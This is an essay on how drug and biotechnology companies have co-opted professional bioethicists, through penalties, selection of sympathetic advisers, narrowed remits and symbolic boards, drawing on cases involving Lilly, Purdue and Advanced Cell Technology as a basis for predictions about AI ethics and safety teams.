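# The co-optation of professional bioethicists, and what it predicts for ethics and safety teams in AI companies

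## What do professional bioethicists do, and what would co-opting them mean?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as whether a trial is too dangerous to run, who should get a scarce organ, and when doctors may switch off a ventilator. Professional bioethicists are paid to analyse these questions or advise on them. In the 1990s, drug and biotechnology companies began to pay for some of this work. Critics called this "ethics for hire", and the bioethicists who took the money answered that nobody changes a company by refusing to talk to it. AI companies have since created comparable jobs on ethics teams, which advise on the social and moral effects of products, and on safety teams, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and work on reducing them. Companies have paid bioethicists for longer, so it is reasonable to look to their history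 for what happens to potential critics who take such jobs.

### How the occupation formed

Bioethics took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, when doctors largely policed their own research and were under heavy criticism for experiments on patients. Philosophers, theologians, lawyers and sociologists entered the field, along with some doctors and scientists. They presented their work as a joint enterprise largely to set it apart from medical self-regulation, according to *What Can History Do for Bioethics?* (Wilson 2011). *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* draws on the historian David Rothman to explain how they then gained official standing. Doctors who testified before Congress denied that there was much to worry about, suggested that outsiders were not competent to judge, and implied that the hearings wasted their time. This frustrated politicians, who set up commissions on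 which doctors were a minority.

By the mid-1970s philosophers dominated the field. In 1979 a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave it a method, which was to settle medical dilemmas by applying four principles: autonomy (respect for a person's own choices), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice.

Many bioethicists teach in universities, often in medical schools. Hospitals became another common workplace after 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on whether the parents of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman with irreversible brain damage, could have her ventilator removed. The court recommended that hospitals set up ethics committees. In 1992 the body that accredits American hospitals began requiring them to have a standing way to resolve ethical disputes. Hospital ethics committees write policy, teach staff and advise on individual cases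 (Brian 2012, *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*). Most of their members are medical professionals with some training in ethics, so people who are not full-time bioethicists do much of the ethics work in hospitals.

Governments also pay bioethicists. Brian counts nine federal bioethics committees in the United States, starting in 1974, and the federal genome programme funded ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to study its effects. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a chapter from the mid-1990s on how the country handles such questions, says that the genome programme's working group found no effective way to turn this research into policy. Companies started paying bioethicists later, usually by hiring individual consultants and occasionally by setting up a standing board.

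In most of these jobs, whoever pays the bioethicist also receives the advice. This can be true of university posts too, because medical schools run their own trials. Brian makes a related complaint that critics of company ethics boards often treat co-optation there as unavoidable, but are less quick to say the same of government committees, where prestige and party loyalty also influence members.

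Nobody needs a licence to do any of this work. A doctor can refuse an employer's improper request by saying she would lose her licence, which protects both her and her patients. A bioethicist cannot refuse on those grounds, and an employer can give anyone the title. In 1998 a task force of two professional societies listed the skills a hospital ethics consultant should have but rejected certification, partly because it might give consultants too much authority and undermine the relationship between doctor and patient. The merged society reversed course in 2009 and approved a committee to set guidelines for accreditation. That plan covered hospital consultants, so a company could still choose anyone to advise it on its research.

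One part of research ethics does have the force of law. An institutional review board, or IRB, is the committee that must approve most American research on human subjects before it starts. The first boards date from the 1960s and were a response to revelations of medical abuse, according to Brian. They became a legal requirement after the scandal of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers told African American men, most of them poor and illiterate, that they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". In fact the researchers were observing what untreated syphilis does to the body. As Babb, in *Regulating Human Research*, recounts, they withheld penicillin after it had proved an effective cure, followed the men for decades and examined their bodies after death, all with federal money. Public outrage over this and similar abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974.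 The Act set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, the statement of principles that still governs American research ethics, and it authorised rules under which federally funded studies on people must go before an IRB. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It checks that subjects consent freely, that the risks are reasonable and that the choice of subjects is fair. (IRBs began as committees of faculty volunteers; many later became professional compliance offices, some of them run for profit.)

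### What Selznick meant by co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick established "co-optation" as a term in social science with a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up to develop a river region. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes his definition of it as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence. Established farming interests in the region could have blocked the agency, so it brought them into its decision-making, made concessions to them, and described the arrangement as grass-roots democracy.

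Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible place because it needs legitimacy or a way of reaching the public. In informal co-optation, it adjusts to people who already have power over it, as the farming interests did. Most bioethicists could not stop a drug company from doing anything, but they can offer it standing with the public, so co-opting them would be nearer to the formal kind.

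In Selznick's account, the absorbing organisation also loses something. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reports that, looking back on the book fifty years later, he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's own goals. Later definitions tend to focus on what the co-opted party loses. One, cited in *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, describes opponents adopting the content of a movement's language "while subverting its *intent*". For bioethicists, co-optation can be defined simply as taking possible critics into an organisation in a way that reduces the threat they pose to it.

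Regulatory capture is different from co-opting a consultant, who has no power to make rules. It happens when a public body with legal powers starts to make or enforce rules for the benefit of the industry it oversees. A company may want both, and *Trust, but Verify*, a commentary on a study of food companies, lists efforts to secure rule-making power separately from friendly relations with credible outsiders, which can earn praise from former critics.

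Bribery is narrower than either, because it requires a payment for a particular decision and two people who know what the payment is for. A co-opted ethicist may have an ordinary contract, disclose it to everyone and believe all her own advice, so evidence that she is honest doesn't rule out co-optation.

### Five forms, and how one would recognise them

Suppose a company wants to test a new asthma drug against a placebo, even though an older drug already works. It retains an ethicist named Hall.

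*Biased judgment* is a shift in the ethicist's view toward the payer's interest, knowingly or not. Hall used to write that giving a placebo is wrong when a good treatment exists. After three years of friendly meetings with the company's scientists, she decides that this trial is an exception. She may have learned something about asthma, so her change of mind alone is weak evidence of bias. A better test would be to give the same case to ethicists with and without company money, ideally with the money assigned at random, and see whether the paid ones are more lenient.

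Under *selection*, Hall's opinions never change. The company read four ethicists' articles and hired Hall, who already defended placebo trials. An experiment on bias would find nothing, yet the advice would be just as convenient for the company. Detecting selection requires comparing what the hired ethicists published before their first payment with opinion in the rest of the field, then checking whose contracts the company renewed. Brian objects that the usual worries about co-optation assume bioethicists are easily manipulated, and that if they were, it would bode poorly for bioethics as a scholarly field. That may be so, but selection also works on people whom nobody could manipulate.

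With a *narrowed remit*, ethicists are allowed to examine some questions but not the business decisions that cause most harm. The company asks Hall about the consent form, but not about the drug's price or whether to publish the results if the drug fails. Her advice on consent may still be excellent. To find evidence of a narrowed remit, one can compare charters and meeting agendas with the decisions that courts or regulators later found to have done damage.

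A *penalty* is the withdrawal of money, a post or access after unwelcome advice or criticism. For example, Hall tells a newspaper that the trial should stop, and the company lets her contract lapse. Managers rarely write down that criticism was the reason, so an investigator has to rely on the timing and on how colleagues who kept quiet were treated. A company that has never dismissed an ethicist may tolerate dissent, or its ethicists may have learned not to voice it.

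The last is *symbolic use*, the display of ethics work that has no effect on decisions. Hall's photograph appears in the annual report, and she meets the managers twice a year, but they approved the trial a month before she first heard of it. Brian describes this suspicion with a theatre term, "byplay", which means action on stage apart from the main action. A dated list of recommendations and decisions would largely settle whether Hall's work affects decisions, if the company shared it.

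Real cases will mix these. Selection and a narrowed remit are probably the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the ethicist remains sincere, free to speak and quite possibly content.

### When the ethicist changes the company

People who join an institution can also reform it from within. *Inclusion as Assimilation, Integration, or Co-optation?* makes this point about former psychiatric patients who take jobs in mental health services. Classifying every such worker as either an independent radical or a co-opted employee overlooks the reforms some of them achieved. It also makes the charge of co-optation impossible to disprove, since merely having the job would count as proof.

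So influence needs its own test. The best evidence would be a decision that cost the company money or slowed it down, that managers had planned to make differently before the ethicist spoke, and that similar companies without an ethicist did not make. A clearer consent form would be some evidence, but an abandoned product would be much stronger evidence, provided the product was not already failing.

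An institution that pays for ethics advice can evidently ignore it without corrupting the advisers. Two federal bodies had very different results. The National Academies committee notes that many observers judged the 1974 commission a success because it led to revised rules for research on human subjects. The committee thought this success might have been impossible without the legal requirement that the health department either accept the commission's recommendations or say publicly why not. In 1978 the department set up an Ethics Advisory Board, which met frequently for two years and produced four documents. The department never acted on the recommendations in the board's main report, and the board was gone by 1980.

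### The charge against the whole profession

Some sociologists and historians would say that an account of co-optation should start before bioethicists' dealings with companies, because bioethicists had already accommodated medicine by accepting its aims.

Renée Fox and Judith Swazey made an early version of this criticism in 1984, after fieldwork in China on what people there called medical morality. According to *Reflective Empiricism and Empirical Animal Ethics*, they thought American bioethics relied too heavily on logical reasoning and universal rules and left no room for values and relationships. They were criticising abstraction more than servility, though someone who does not study the hospital as an institution is unlikely to object to much about it. Fox and Swazey also conceded that social scientists had stayed away from bioethics as much because of their own habits of mind as because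 of anything bioethicists did.

In 2002 the sociologist John Evans described a move from "thick" to "thin" debate. In a thick debate people argue about which ends are worth pursuing, such as whether anyone should redesign human genes, while in a thin one they take the end as given and ask whether the means are safe and the subjects have consented. Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, an early bioethics institute, had seen a similar drift from prophetic to regulatory ethics. *Adapt or perish?* places part of the change in the 1980s, when professional ethicists turned to case studies and concrete dilemmas. Broad attacks on medicine, such as Ivan Illich's *Medical Nemesis*, had been prominent in the 1970s.

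The historian Tina Stevens went furthest, arguing in *Bioethics in America* that the movement aided authority. She says bioethicists let doctors and researchers stay on course by managing the public's fears of new technology. In her view, bioethics found lasting institutional homes because it defused the challenges of the 1960s. In the terms used above, Stevens describes selection and Evans describes a narrowed remit, both on the scale of a profession, and either could happen without any bioethicist acting in bad faith.

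The critics show that the bioethics that survived was largely a kind medical institutions could tolerate. That alone does not show why it survived, and we cannot compare it with a history in which bioethics was more hostile to those institutions. Rothman's account, in which doctors fought outside scrutiny and lost, is also in tension with the idea that the outsiders were there to help them.

Bioethicists reacted badly to the criticism. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist who has also written the field's history, accused the historians of bullying "the new kid on the block" and rejected the picture of his colleagues as "subservient apologists for the medical establishment". Wilson, himself a historian, offers a more useful defence, arguing that the critics mistake one school, the philosophers with their principles, for the entire field. Callahan, as much an insider as anyone, complained in 1982 that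 bioethics was indifferent to history and social context. In Britain, the philosopher Mary Warnock and the lawyer Ian Kennedy demanded an end to medical self-regulation while promising that doctors would gain from the change, so they are hard to classify as either rebels or apologists.

Paul Root Wolpe, a sociologist and bioethicist whom Brian cites, grants much of what the critics say. He writes that bioethics provided moral justification for the products of biotechnology and so made the industry legitimate. He and Glenn McGee held that bioethics grew stronger by helping industry take part in debates over the moral questions. The remaining dispute is whether limits on the means are worth having when the ends stay the same. Tuskegee is the best example for the defence, since honest consent and outside review would have stopped that study without anyone first having to question the purposes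 of medicine. The same rules would not have affected which diseases researchers chose to work on or who could afford the cure.

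## What did drug and biotech companies buy when they funded bioethics?

The profession's critics were thinking of bioethicists who worked for universities, hospitals and governments. By the end of the 1990s, many of the best-known bioethicists also had dealings with drug and biotechnology companies. *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) lists who was paying whom.

Carl Elliott's father was a doctor, and the family's house was full of toys and pens from drug salesmen. Elliott could see why companies courted someone who wrote prescriptions, but he was a philosopher at a bioethics centre and wondered what they could want from people like him. He concluded that they were buying reputation, because a company that has consulted ethicists looks better to its critics whatever it goes on to do. Ethics consultants, he wrote, "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". That would be symbolic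 use, but in the best-documented cases the companies seem to have wanted something slightly different.

### Gifts, fees and sponsored articles

The largest sums Elliott could name went to institutions. SmithKline Beecham gave $1 million for a genetics programme at Stanford's Center for Biomedical Ethics. The foundation of Aventis, another drug company, gave $587,870 for a project on research integrity at the Midwest Bioethics Center in Kansas City, and Merck's foundation paid for ethics centres in several cities, including Ankara and Pretoria. At the University of Pennsylvania, the bioethics centre run by Arthur Caplan had nine corporate supporters, including Pfizer, AstraZeneca and the stem-cell company Geron. At the time, Caplan was advising doctors not to accept gifts from drug companies. Donors could also endow a professorship. Elliott's example is Toronto's Sun Life Chair in Bioethics,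 named after an insurance company.

Companies also paid individual bioethicists for their time. Evan DeRenzo, of the Center for Ethics at Washington Hospital Center, charged Janssen Pharmaceuticals by the hour to sit in on meetings, review research protocols and help develop policy. Others joined company advisory boards: Ronald Green of Dartmouth advised Advanced Cell Technology, Karen Lebacqz of the Pacific School of Religion advised Geron, and Caplan advised Celera Genomics and DuPont. Some bioethicists took fees for such work and others did it unpaid. At the low end, Foreview, a firm that matched academics with businesses, offered Elliott $175 for each client question he answered. Elliott also lists Harold Shapiro, who drew a salary as a director of Dow Chemical while he chaired the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, though Dow was presumably paying him to help run the company and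 not for his views on ethics.

Elliott gives almost no figures for consulting fees, because bioethicists who disclosed a connection did not disclose the amount. He complained that readers could not tell an author who had received a hundred dollars from one who had received hundreds of thousands. Most bioethics journals did not require authors to disclose anything. So the sums we know are mostly gifts to centres, which may be a poor guide to what a typical paid bioethicist earned.

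A few years later, some of the funded work had been published. *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (Elliott 2005) lists articles funded by Lilly on recruiting homeless people for research; by Glaxo, Merck and Pfizer on biotechnology in the developing world; by Geron on stem-cell research; and by antidepressant makers on placebo trials of mood-altering drugs. These topics are closely related to the sponsors' business. Antidepressant makers, for instance, have an interest in placebo trials because they usually need fewer participants than comparisons with an existing drug, and so cost less. The authors all disclosed who paid them.

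Elliott's critics said that he had read the funding statements and skipped the papers. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics*, an unsigned reply by a bioethicist who had resigned as chair of Advanced Cell Technology's ethics board, makes this point angrily, with one very good example. Pfizer paid for an article in the *American Journal of Bioethics* on drug companies' gifts to doctors, and the article concluded that the practice was pervasive and unethical. If Pfizer wanted a favorable conclusion, it didn't get one. The writer adds that company money made it possible for bioethicists to challenge industry so pointedly, which is harder to check. One paper doesn't show that the others were equally independent, but it does show that a paper's independence can't be judged from its sponsors alone.

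### Lilly and the Hastings Center

David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian of psychiatry at the University of Wales, had been writing since 1991 that Prozac and similar antidepressants could make some patients suicidal. Healy (2008) recalls in *Academic Stalking and Brand Fascism* that Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, at first responded by inviting him to meetings and asking him to consult.

In the spring of 2000, Healy contributed "Good Science or Good Business?" to a special issue of the *Hastings Center Report*, the journal of the institute that Callahan had helped to found. Elliott had helped put together the issue, titled "Prozac, Alienation, and the Self". By Healy's account, the four other articles assumed that Prozac worked well and disagreed about whether people who were not depressed should have it too. Healy argued that the drug was not particularly effective, that it looked better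 than it was because negative trials went unreported and companies concealed data on its hazards, and that ghostwriters were producing more and more of the articles about it. He also pointed out that estimates of depression had risen from fifty people per million in the 1950s to 100,000 per million.

Lilly then withdrew its yearly $25,000 gift to the Center, citing the special issue. It called the information in the issue "biased and scientifically unfounded" and was especially critical of Healy. The gift was small for a drug company, but it was the Center's largest annual corporate gift.

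The editors had published the issue without regard to how Lilly might react. Some bioethicists found this encouraging, since it suggested that they could always turn down company money. Others worried that future editors might choose differently. They thought that if enough people had to choose between an article and a donation, donors would eventually get their way.

The editors did less well on disclosure. Healy had testified as an expert witness for families suing Lilly and other companies over suicides and killings, and the journal did not tell its readers. James Coyne, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote to ask about this in 2001. According to Coyne's *Lessons in Conflict of Interest*, the editor, Gregory Kaebnick, replied that the journal had no official conflict-of-interest policy when it considered the article. He said it would probably have added a note about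 Healy's court work had it known to, and that the case had prompted it to adopt a policy. The journal did not take up Coyne's offer of a letter on the subject, and Coyne says it never told its readers why the policy had changed. Coyne isn't a neutral witness either. Healy says Coyne had consulted for Lilly and other companies, and had links with a public-relations agency that worked for Lilly.

Lilly withdrew its gift as a penalty, and the case is unusually clear because the company put its reason in writing. The gift had evidently not bought Lilly any say over what the journal printed. Withdrawing it may have been more useful to the company, as a warning to other centres, though nobody has shown that any of them turned down an article as a result. Lilly's staff did think about withholding sponsorship from conferences. A freedom-of-information request to the company's British arm turned up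 109 items, and in one that Healy reproduces, someone reports a good talk with a huge turnout and concludes, "Lesson no sponsor if Healy present in future."

### Healy's lost post in Toronto

Healy was by then planning to move to Canada. In May 2000 the University of Toronto and its Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, a teaching hospital, had offered him a professorship and the job of running the hospital's mood disorders clinic. On 30 November he gave a lecture there and mentioned his worries about Prozac and suicide. A week later he got an email withdrawing the offer because his approach was not compatible with the centre's goals.

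Paul Garfinkel, the centre's president, told the Canadian Medical Association Journal that Healy had expressed extreme views incompatible with the scientific evidence, and that Lilly had nothing to do with the decision. He acknowledged that he had neither attended the lecture nor heard a recording. Lilly had given more than $1.5 million to the centre's building campaign and had recently paid for $1.3 million of research there. Elliott reports that the programme Healy was going to direct got 52 per cent of its funding from companies.

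People had some reason to be suspicious. Apotex, a maker of generic drugs, had promised the same university $20 million, then threatened to withdraw it unless the university's president lobbied the federal government on drug patents. He did, and apologised when the story came out. Healy's opinions were also already known when Toronto made its offer. The centre's physician-in-chief, David Goldbloom, conceded this but argued that Healy had since become more extreme, which Healy denied. Emails from before the lecture, obtained by Times Higher Education, contained no sign that the heads of the centre were wary of hiring someone Lilly had criticised.

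None of this shows that Lilly intervened. Healy believes that Charles Nemeroff, a prominent American psychiatrist who also spoke at the Toronto meeting, told people at the university that hiring Healy would be a mistake, but he heard this secondhand. Even Healy's defenders did not insist that Lilly was involved. In *Academic freedom in jeopardy at Toronto*, the Canadian Association of University Teachers said that the university's denial "may well be true" but objected that it had still revoked a senior academic's contract because of what he said in a talk.

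Healy sued, and the parties settled in April 2002. The university appointed him a visiting professor and declared its support for the free expression of critical views. CAUT's *'A Complete Vindication' for David Healy* treats this outcome as a victory. TES's *Toronto settles in academic freedom battle* (2002) reports that, as part of the settlement, Healy accepted assurances that drug companies had played no role.

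Coyne's rival theory is that the company that mattered was Pharmacia. Healy had been speaking and writing in favour of its antidepressant reboxetine, a competitor of Prozac, and he says Toronto first approached him at a meeting Pharmacia sponsored. Coyne suggests that Healy became less useful to the centre when American regulators turned reboxetine down, but they did so in May 2001, about five months after he lost the job.

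Healy's employer penalised him for a lecture, and Lilly's involvement remains an allegation. The episode may have frightened bioethicists, but Healy was a psychiatrist applying for a largely clinical post, not a bioethicist.

### Rationing and the price of Xigris

In critical care, by contrast, Lilly paid for the ethics work itself. In the early 2000s it was selling Xigris, a drug for sepsis, an often fatal reaction to infection that killed more than 200,000 Americans a year. Xigris was the only approved drug for sepsis and cost about $8,000 per patient, according to KPBS's *Report Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006). Lilly hoped to sell at least $1 billion worth a year, but after five years annual sales were $200 million.

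Hospitals were reluctant to pay for Xigris, so Lilly hired a public-relations firm, Belsito and Company, to change their minds. According to Rampton, who reports on the public-relations industry, the premise of Belsito's campaign, "The Ethics, the Urgency and the Potential", was that not using the drug was unethical. Lilly also gave $1.8 million to a group of doctors and bioethicists, who formed the Values, Ethics, and Rationing in Critical Care Task Force to study how intensive-care units decide which patients go without care. Meanwhile, Belsito spread the word that doctors had to ration Xigris and choose who would live.

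*Surviving sepsis* (2006), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that October, made these dealings widely known. According to Rampton's summary, the article accused Lilly of starting false reports of a shortage and counted the task force as part of the marketing. Robert Danner, an infectious-disease expert at the National Institutes of Health who was speaking for himself, told KPBS much the same. Lilly denied masterminding anything. Its spokeswoman, Judy Kay Moore, said it "gave a grant to these groups and off they went to do their work". The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a separate group that wrote treatment guidelines with mostly Lilly money, had also used Belsito, which Moore called a coincidence. Mitchell Levy, a critical-care doctor who chaired the task force and helped lead the guidelines campaign, saw nothing wrong with company funding as long as everyone was open about it,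 though he said relying on public money would be purer if there were enough of it.

Levy co-wrote a paper on the task force's subject, *Rationing in the intensive care unit*, with Truog, Brock and others. It argues that nobody can limit the cost of critical care and still distribute it justly without some rationing, which it defines as withholding beneficial treatment from some people because resources are limited. The abstract doesn't read like an advertisement, and a hospital administrator could have used its argument to refuse an $8,000 drug. In *Who gets what in critical care*, Levy discussed a survey of clinicians and complained that doctors made rationing decisions haphazardly at the bedside and felt bad about them. That is a real problem, and people could care about it without a grant from Lilly.

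Still, Lilly could gain from the discussion whatever the members concluded. Anyone debating whether it is fair to deny patients Xigris because of its cost has already accepted that Xigris helps them. The task force's subject did not include whether the drug worked, which was the question that mattered most to patients. Lilly took the drug off the market in 2011, after a further trial failed to show that it saved lives.

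This case fits the narrowed remit best of the five forms of co-optation. Lilly only had to fund people who were interested in a question other than whether the drug worked. There is no sign that anyone forbade the members to discuss whether it did. Elliott writes in a later book, quoted in Scientific American's *Reading "White Coat, Black Hat"*, that the best way to enlist bioethicists in consumer capitalism is to convince them that they are working for social justice.

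### Purdue Pharma and the Center for Practical Bioethics

The best figures on company money in bioethics come from a Senate investigation of opioid makers. *Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers' Financial Relationships* (Grassley and Wyden, 2020) lists what these companies reported paying to medical societies, patient groups and one bioethics centre, the Center for Practical Bioethics in Kansas City. This was formerly the Midwest Bioethics Center, which had taken Aventis's money. Between 1997 and early 2012 it received $3,661,746 from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

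That was about a fifth of the $18.7 million that Purdue listed, and slightly more than any other organisation on the list received, including the American Pain Foundation, which campaigned for wider use of opioids. The Center received more than half of its Purdue money between 2008 and 2011, after Purdue had admitted in a 2007 criminal case that it had misled people about OxyContin's risk of addiction. In 2011 alone the Center got $934,770, about 37 times Lilly's annual gift to the Hastings Center.

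In 2007, Purdue staff reviewed talking points drafted with the American Pain Foundation for a coalition of drug makers and advocacy groups. One Purdue official wrote in the margin, "Do we want an ethical message", and suggested something about the moral obligation to treat suffering. A foundation employee changed the text accordingly. Nobody has published a document in which Purdue tells the Center what to say.

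The Center's founder, Myra Christopher, had long been delivering that message. BioEdge describes her as an outspoken advocate of pain relief, especially for the dying, who always insisted that the money came without conditions. In November 2010 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published an article, with Christopher as last author, on pain contracts, the agreements that some doctors ask patients to sign before prescribing opioids. The journal's editors also had ties to the Center. In Bioethics Today, the journal confirms that the Center was paying one of them, Summer Johnson, to direct a teaching programme, but says that outside reviewers had assessed the article, that neither editor had received support from Purdue, and that the Center had no role in editorial decisions.

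The Center's staff also had some access to government. Drug Discovery and Development reports that two of them sat on a federal panel on pain, and one held a chair that Purdue had created with $1.5 million. Senator Ron Wyden objected that drug makers might be influencing policies meant to reduce the use of their products.

Grassley and Wyden describe at length how other groups played down addiction or lobbied against limits on prescribing, but they give no example of the Center doing either. The Center promised to cooperate fully with the first Senate inquiry in 2012, and its drug-company income shrank afterward. It received $331,500 from opioid makers between 2012 and 2016, including $144,000 from Purdue, and nothing from any drug company in 2017 or 2018.

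If this was co-optation, Purdue probably selected people who already agreed with it. The view that doctors treat pain too timidly is respectable and older than OxyContin, so Purdue could find people who sincerely held it and help them reach a wider audience. Healy thinks drug companies usually work this way, and that their power lies less in buying off experts than in choosing views that suit them and promoting those views widely. The payment records cannot show that this happened here, because they contain nothing about Christopher's views before Purdue's first payment.

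Little is known about company money in bioethics since 2020. One reason is that the government's Open Payments database, which records what drug companies pay doctors, did not cover payments to tax-exempt organisations. Senators Grassley and Wyden asked Congress to add them. A fee to a philosopher would not appear in the database either. Outsiders trying to learn about a centre's income mostly have to rely on what the centre chooses to publish, or on investigators with the power to demand its accounts. The senators used that power because opioids were killing vast numbers of people, and most grants to bioethicists will never attract such attention.

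### Cases that never became scandals

We know about these cases because something went wrong in public. Lilly withdrew a gift, Toronto withdrew a job, and a medical journal and the Senate looked into two marketing campaigns. Penalties may therefore be less typical than these cases suggest, since a company that picks an agreeable ethicist has nobody to punish and gives reporters nothing to write about. Michael West, who founded Geron and later ran Advanced Cell Technology, said in an interview quoted by Elliott that ethics has no ground rules, so "it all depends on who you pick". Elliott finds few bioethicists who have suffered for their candour and takes this as a sign that few of them challenge anyone. That is plausible, but there would also be few if companies listened to advice they disliked.

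Nobody has counted the payments, so we can't say what share of them led to trouble. Elliott describes a field with a great deal of corporate money in it. The reply in Bioethics Today describes a dozen small grants to two or three centres, and says that hardly any of the resulting papers look bought. The two accounts also differ on smaller things, such as how the crowd reacted when the lawyer Alan Milstein said in a talk that he was proud to have sued bioethicists. Elliott used to tell audiences that the crowd broke into applause, but the reply says that the recording has laughter and one person clapping.

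Milstein was referring to Arthur Caplan, whom he had named in a lawsuit against the University of Pennsylvania over the death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in a gene-therapy trial there in 1999. Being named in a lawsuit doesn't show that Caplan did anything wrong, or that sponsors' money affected what he said about the trial. His centre did have a long list of corporate sponsors, which makes it look like an obvious example of what critics feared.

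The most serious gap in the evidence concerns cases where paid ethicists may have changed a company's plans. If an ethicist on retainer told a company that a planned study was wrong and the company dropped it, neither would have had much reason to tell the press, and the ethicist may well have signed a confidentiality agreement.

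## What did ethics committees inside drug and biotech companies change?

When an ethicist talks a company out of something, usually only the ethicist and the company know about it. Mark Frankel, of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, questioned both groups in two small surveys in the 2000s. Ten of the eleven biotechnology companies that answered said they had made their consultants' advice part of company policy, and none said they had ignored it. The 21 consultants who answered charged an average of $150 an hour and rated their own usefulness 8 out of 10, but a third of them did not know whether or how the companies had used their advice. Frankel himself was a paid member of an advisory group at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and he told Brian that he didn't know what the company did with the group's advice either.

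To learn more, Brian, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, conducted over 40 interviews, most of them about standing ethics boards at SmithKline Beecham, Advanced Cell Technology and Eli Lilly. She never sat in on a meeting or read a consultation report. She heard the minutes of only one meeting, at Advanced Cell Technology, when the chairman read them aloud to her. Nobody then working at that company would talk to her, SmithKline Beecham's executives at first tried to stop her, and Lilly's chief medical officer gave her fifteen minutes. She expects that she knows very little of what happened. Nearly all her evidence comes from people who set up the boards or served on them, and who had a strong motive to think the boards worthwhile.

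### SmithKline Beecham's private seminar

In the mid-1990s SmithKline Beecham, one of the world's largest drug companies, was moving into genetics. Its vice president of research, George Poste, thought this would raise questions the company shouldn't try to answer alone, so he set up the Ethics and Public Policy Board, which he says was the first bioethics committee in any company. He recruited ten eminent men, including the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the bioethicist John Harris, and Ian Kennedy, the lawyer who had campaigned against medical self-regulation in Britain. They met for two days three times a year, alternating between Britain and the United States. The company flew them business class and paid them sums that none of them would disclose to Brian.

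The board had no power over research and did not make recommendations. Poste picked a topic, such as genetic testing, gene patents or genetically modified organisms. Somebody gave a talk, and the members argued about it with the company's scientists. One member called it a high-powered seminar. Another didn't think anyone had lied to him, but was confident that the company withheld information when research was commercially important.

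The ethics board's discussions could be remote from the company's business. SmithKline Beecham held patent rights to the gene for hemochromatosis, a common inherited disorder in which iron builds up in the body, and enforced them aggressively against other laboratories. By one estimate, the patents reduced the number of laboratories offering the test by 30 per cent. The board did discuss patent policy. Some members wanted narrower patents, while the company's people emphasised the need to raise money for research. But none of the members could remember discussing hemochromatosis.

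The board might deserve some credit for the company's decision not to develop genetic tests for conditions that had no decent treatment. Brian could not establish whether the board influenced that decision, and she found no evidence that the board measurably affected anything else the company did.

The board may have had more effect on its members than on the company. One member thought the company gained less from their advice than from members presenting "a more sophisticated industry viewpoint" in their talks, teaching and writing. He had come to believe that executives were not just interested in money. He may have been right, in which case he had learned something. But such a board would also be a good way for a company to make influential critics less of a threat, and it would work best on people who weren't critics to begin with. A colleague recalled approvingly that nobody on the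 board held an "extreme" view, and his example of one was opposing all research on embryos, a view many people hold.

SmithKline Beecham never told the public that its ethics board existed, even when members suggested doing so, so the usual charge that company boards are for show does not fit it well. The board ended when the company became GlaxoSmithKline and Poste left. GlaxoSmithKline started another a few years later under its chief medical officer, and those meetings stopped when he retired.

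### Geron and Advanced Cell Technology

Small companies working with human embryos had more urgent reasons to want advice. Federal rules on human subjects generally didn't cover their research, because they paid for it privately.

Geron had one of the first ethics boards. Its founder, Michael West, says he began arranging the board in 1994, after meetings with theologians in Berkeley. In other accounts, it began with Thomas Okarma, the head of Geron's stem-cell programme, who approached ethicists at Stanford and the same Berkeley theologians in 1997. West left in 1998 and never attended a meeting. By his account, Geron put the board's proceedings and its proposed guidelines for embryonic stem-cell research online the day the first scientific papers came out, and the company's chief executive rang to thank him. If so, the board had written rules years before the National Academies published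 theirs in 2005. The rules also made Geron look well prepared, and West doesn't say whether they changed what anyone did in the laboratory.

Brian interviewed members of Geron's board only for comparison. One of them, Laurie Zoloth, told her that a company board is worth having only if its members see themselves as responsible to the public and are willing to leave and to air their disagreements. Zoloth was less concerned about fees. In *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, an article about the consulting business, she points out that people who work for free still get "the access to power and the access to secret knowledge", both of which can help their careers. She recommends that nobody consult alone and that ethicists disclose all their clients.

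Advanced Cell Technology, where West went next, is a good test of her point because its ethicists earned almost nothing. In November 1998 the company announced that it had made hybrid cells from human and cow material, and President Clinton asked his bioethics commission to look into it. West attended the hearing at his own expense. Soon afterwards he formed an Ethics Advisory Board, although he denies that the uproar was the reason. Ronald Green chaired the board, which first met in August 2000. Its members were ethicists, clinicians and scientists, along with one "community member", whom they didn't replace when she left. Members could claim $200 a day plus travel, but several refused the fee, and the company was often slow to pay the others.

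The board's members had all accepted embryo research in principle before they joined. One member compared this with committees on animal research, saying that someone who opposes every animal experiment could not contribute anything useful to them. Choosing members this way is reasonable if the committee's job is to decide how to do the research, but it meant the board was never going to decide whether the research should be done at all.

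West says he wanted to give the board formal authority to stop or delay a study, but the company's lawyer told him this would breach his duty to shareholders. He gave it the "power of the pen" instead. Members could see anything they asked for, and if they disliked it they could denounce the company in a newspaper, as long as they did not reveal technical secrets.

They seem to have had a real effect on one project. The company needed women's eggs to clone human embryos as a source of stem cells. The board worked out how to recruit donors, what to tell them about the risks, and how much money would amount to undue pressure. The company's lawyer wanted donors to waive any claim to the profits. Federal rules forbid such waivers, and the board fought to follow them even though they didn't bind the company. West says he held up the research for 18 months while the members designed the consent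 process, and that many of his colleagues thought he was being silly, since no law required him to have a board.

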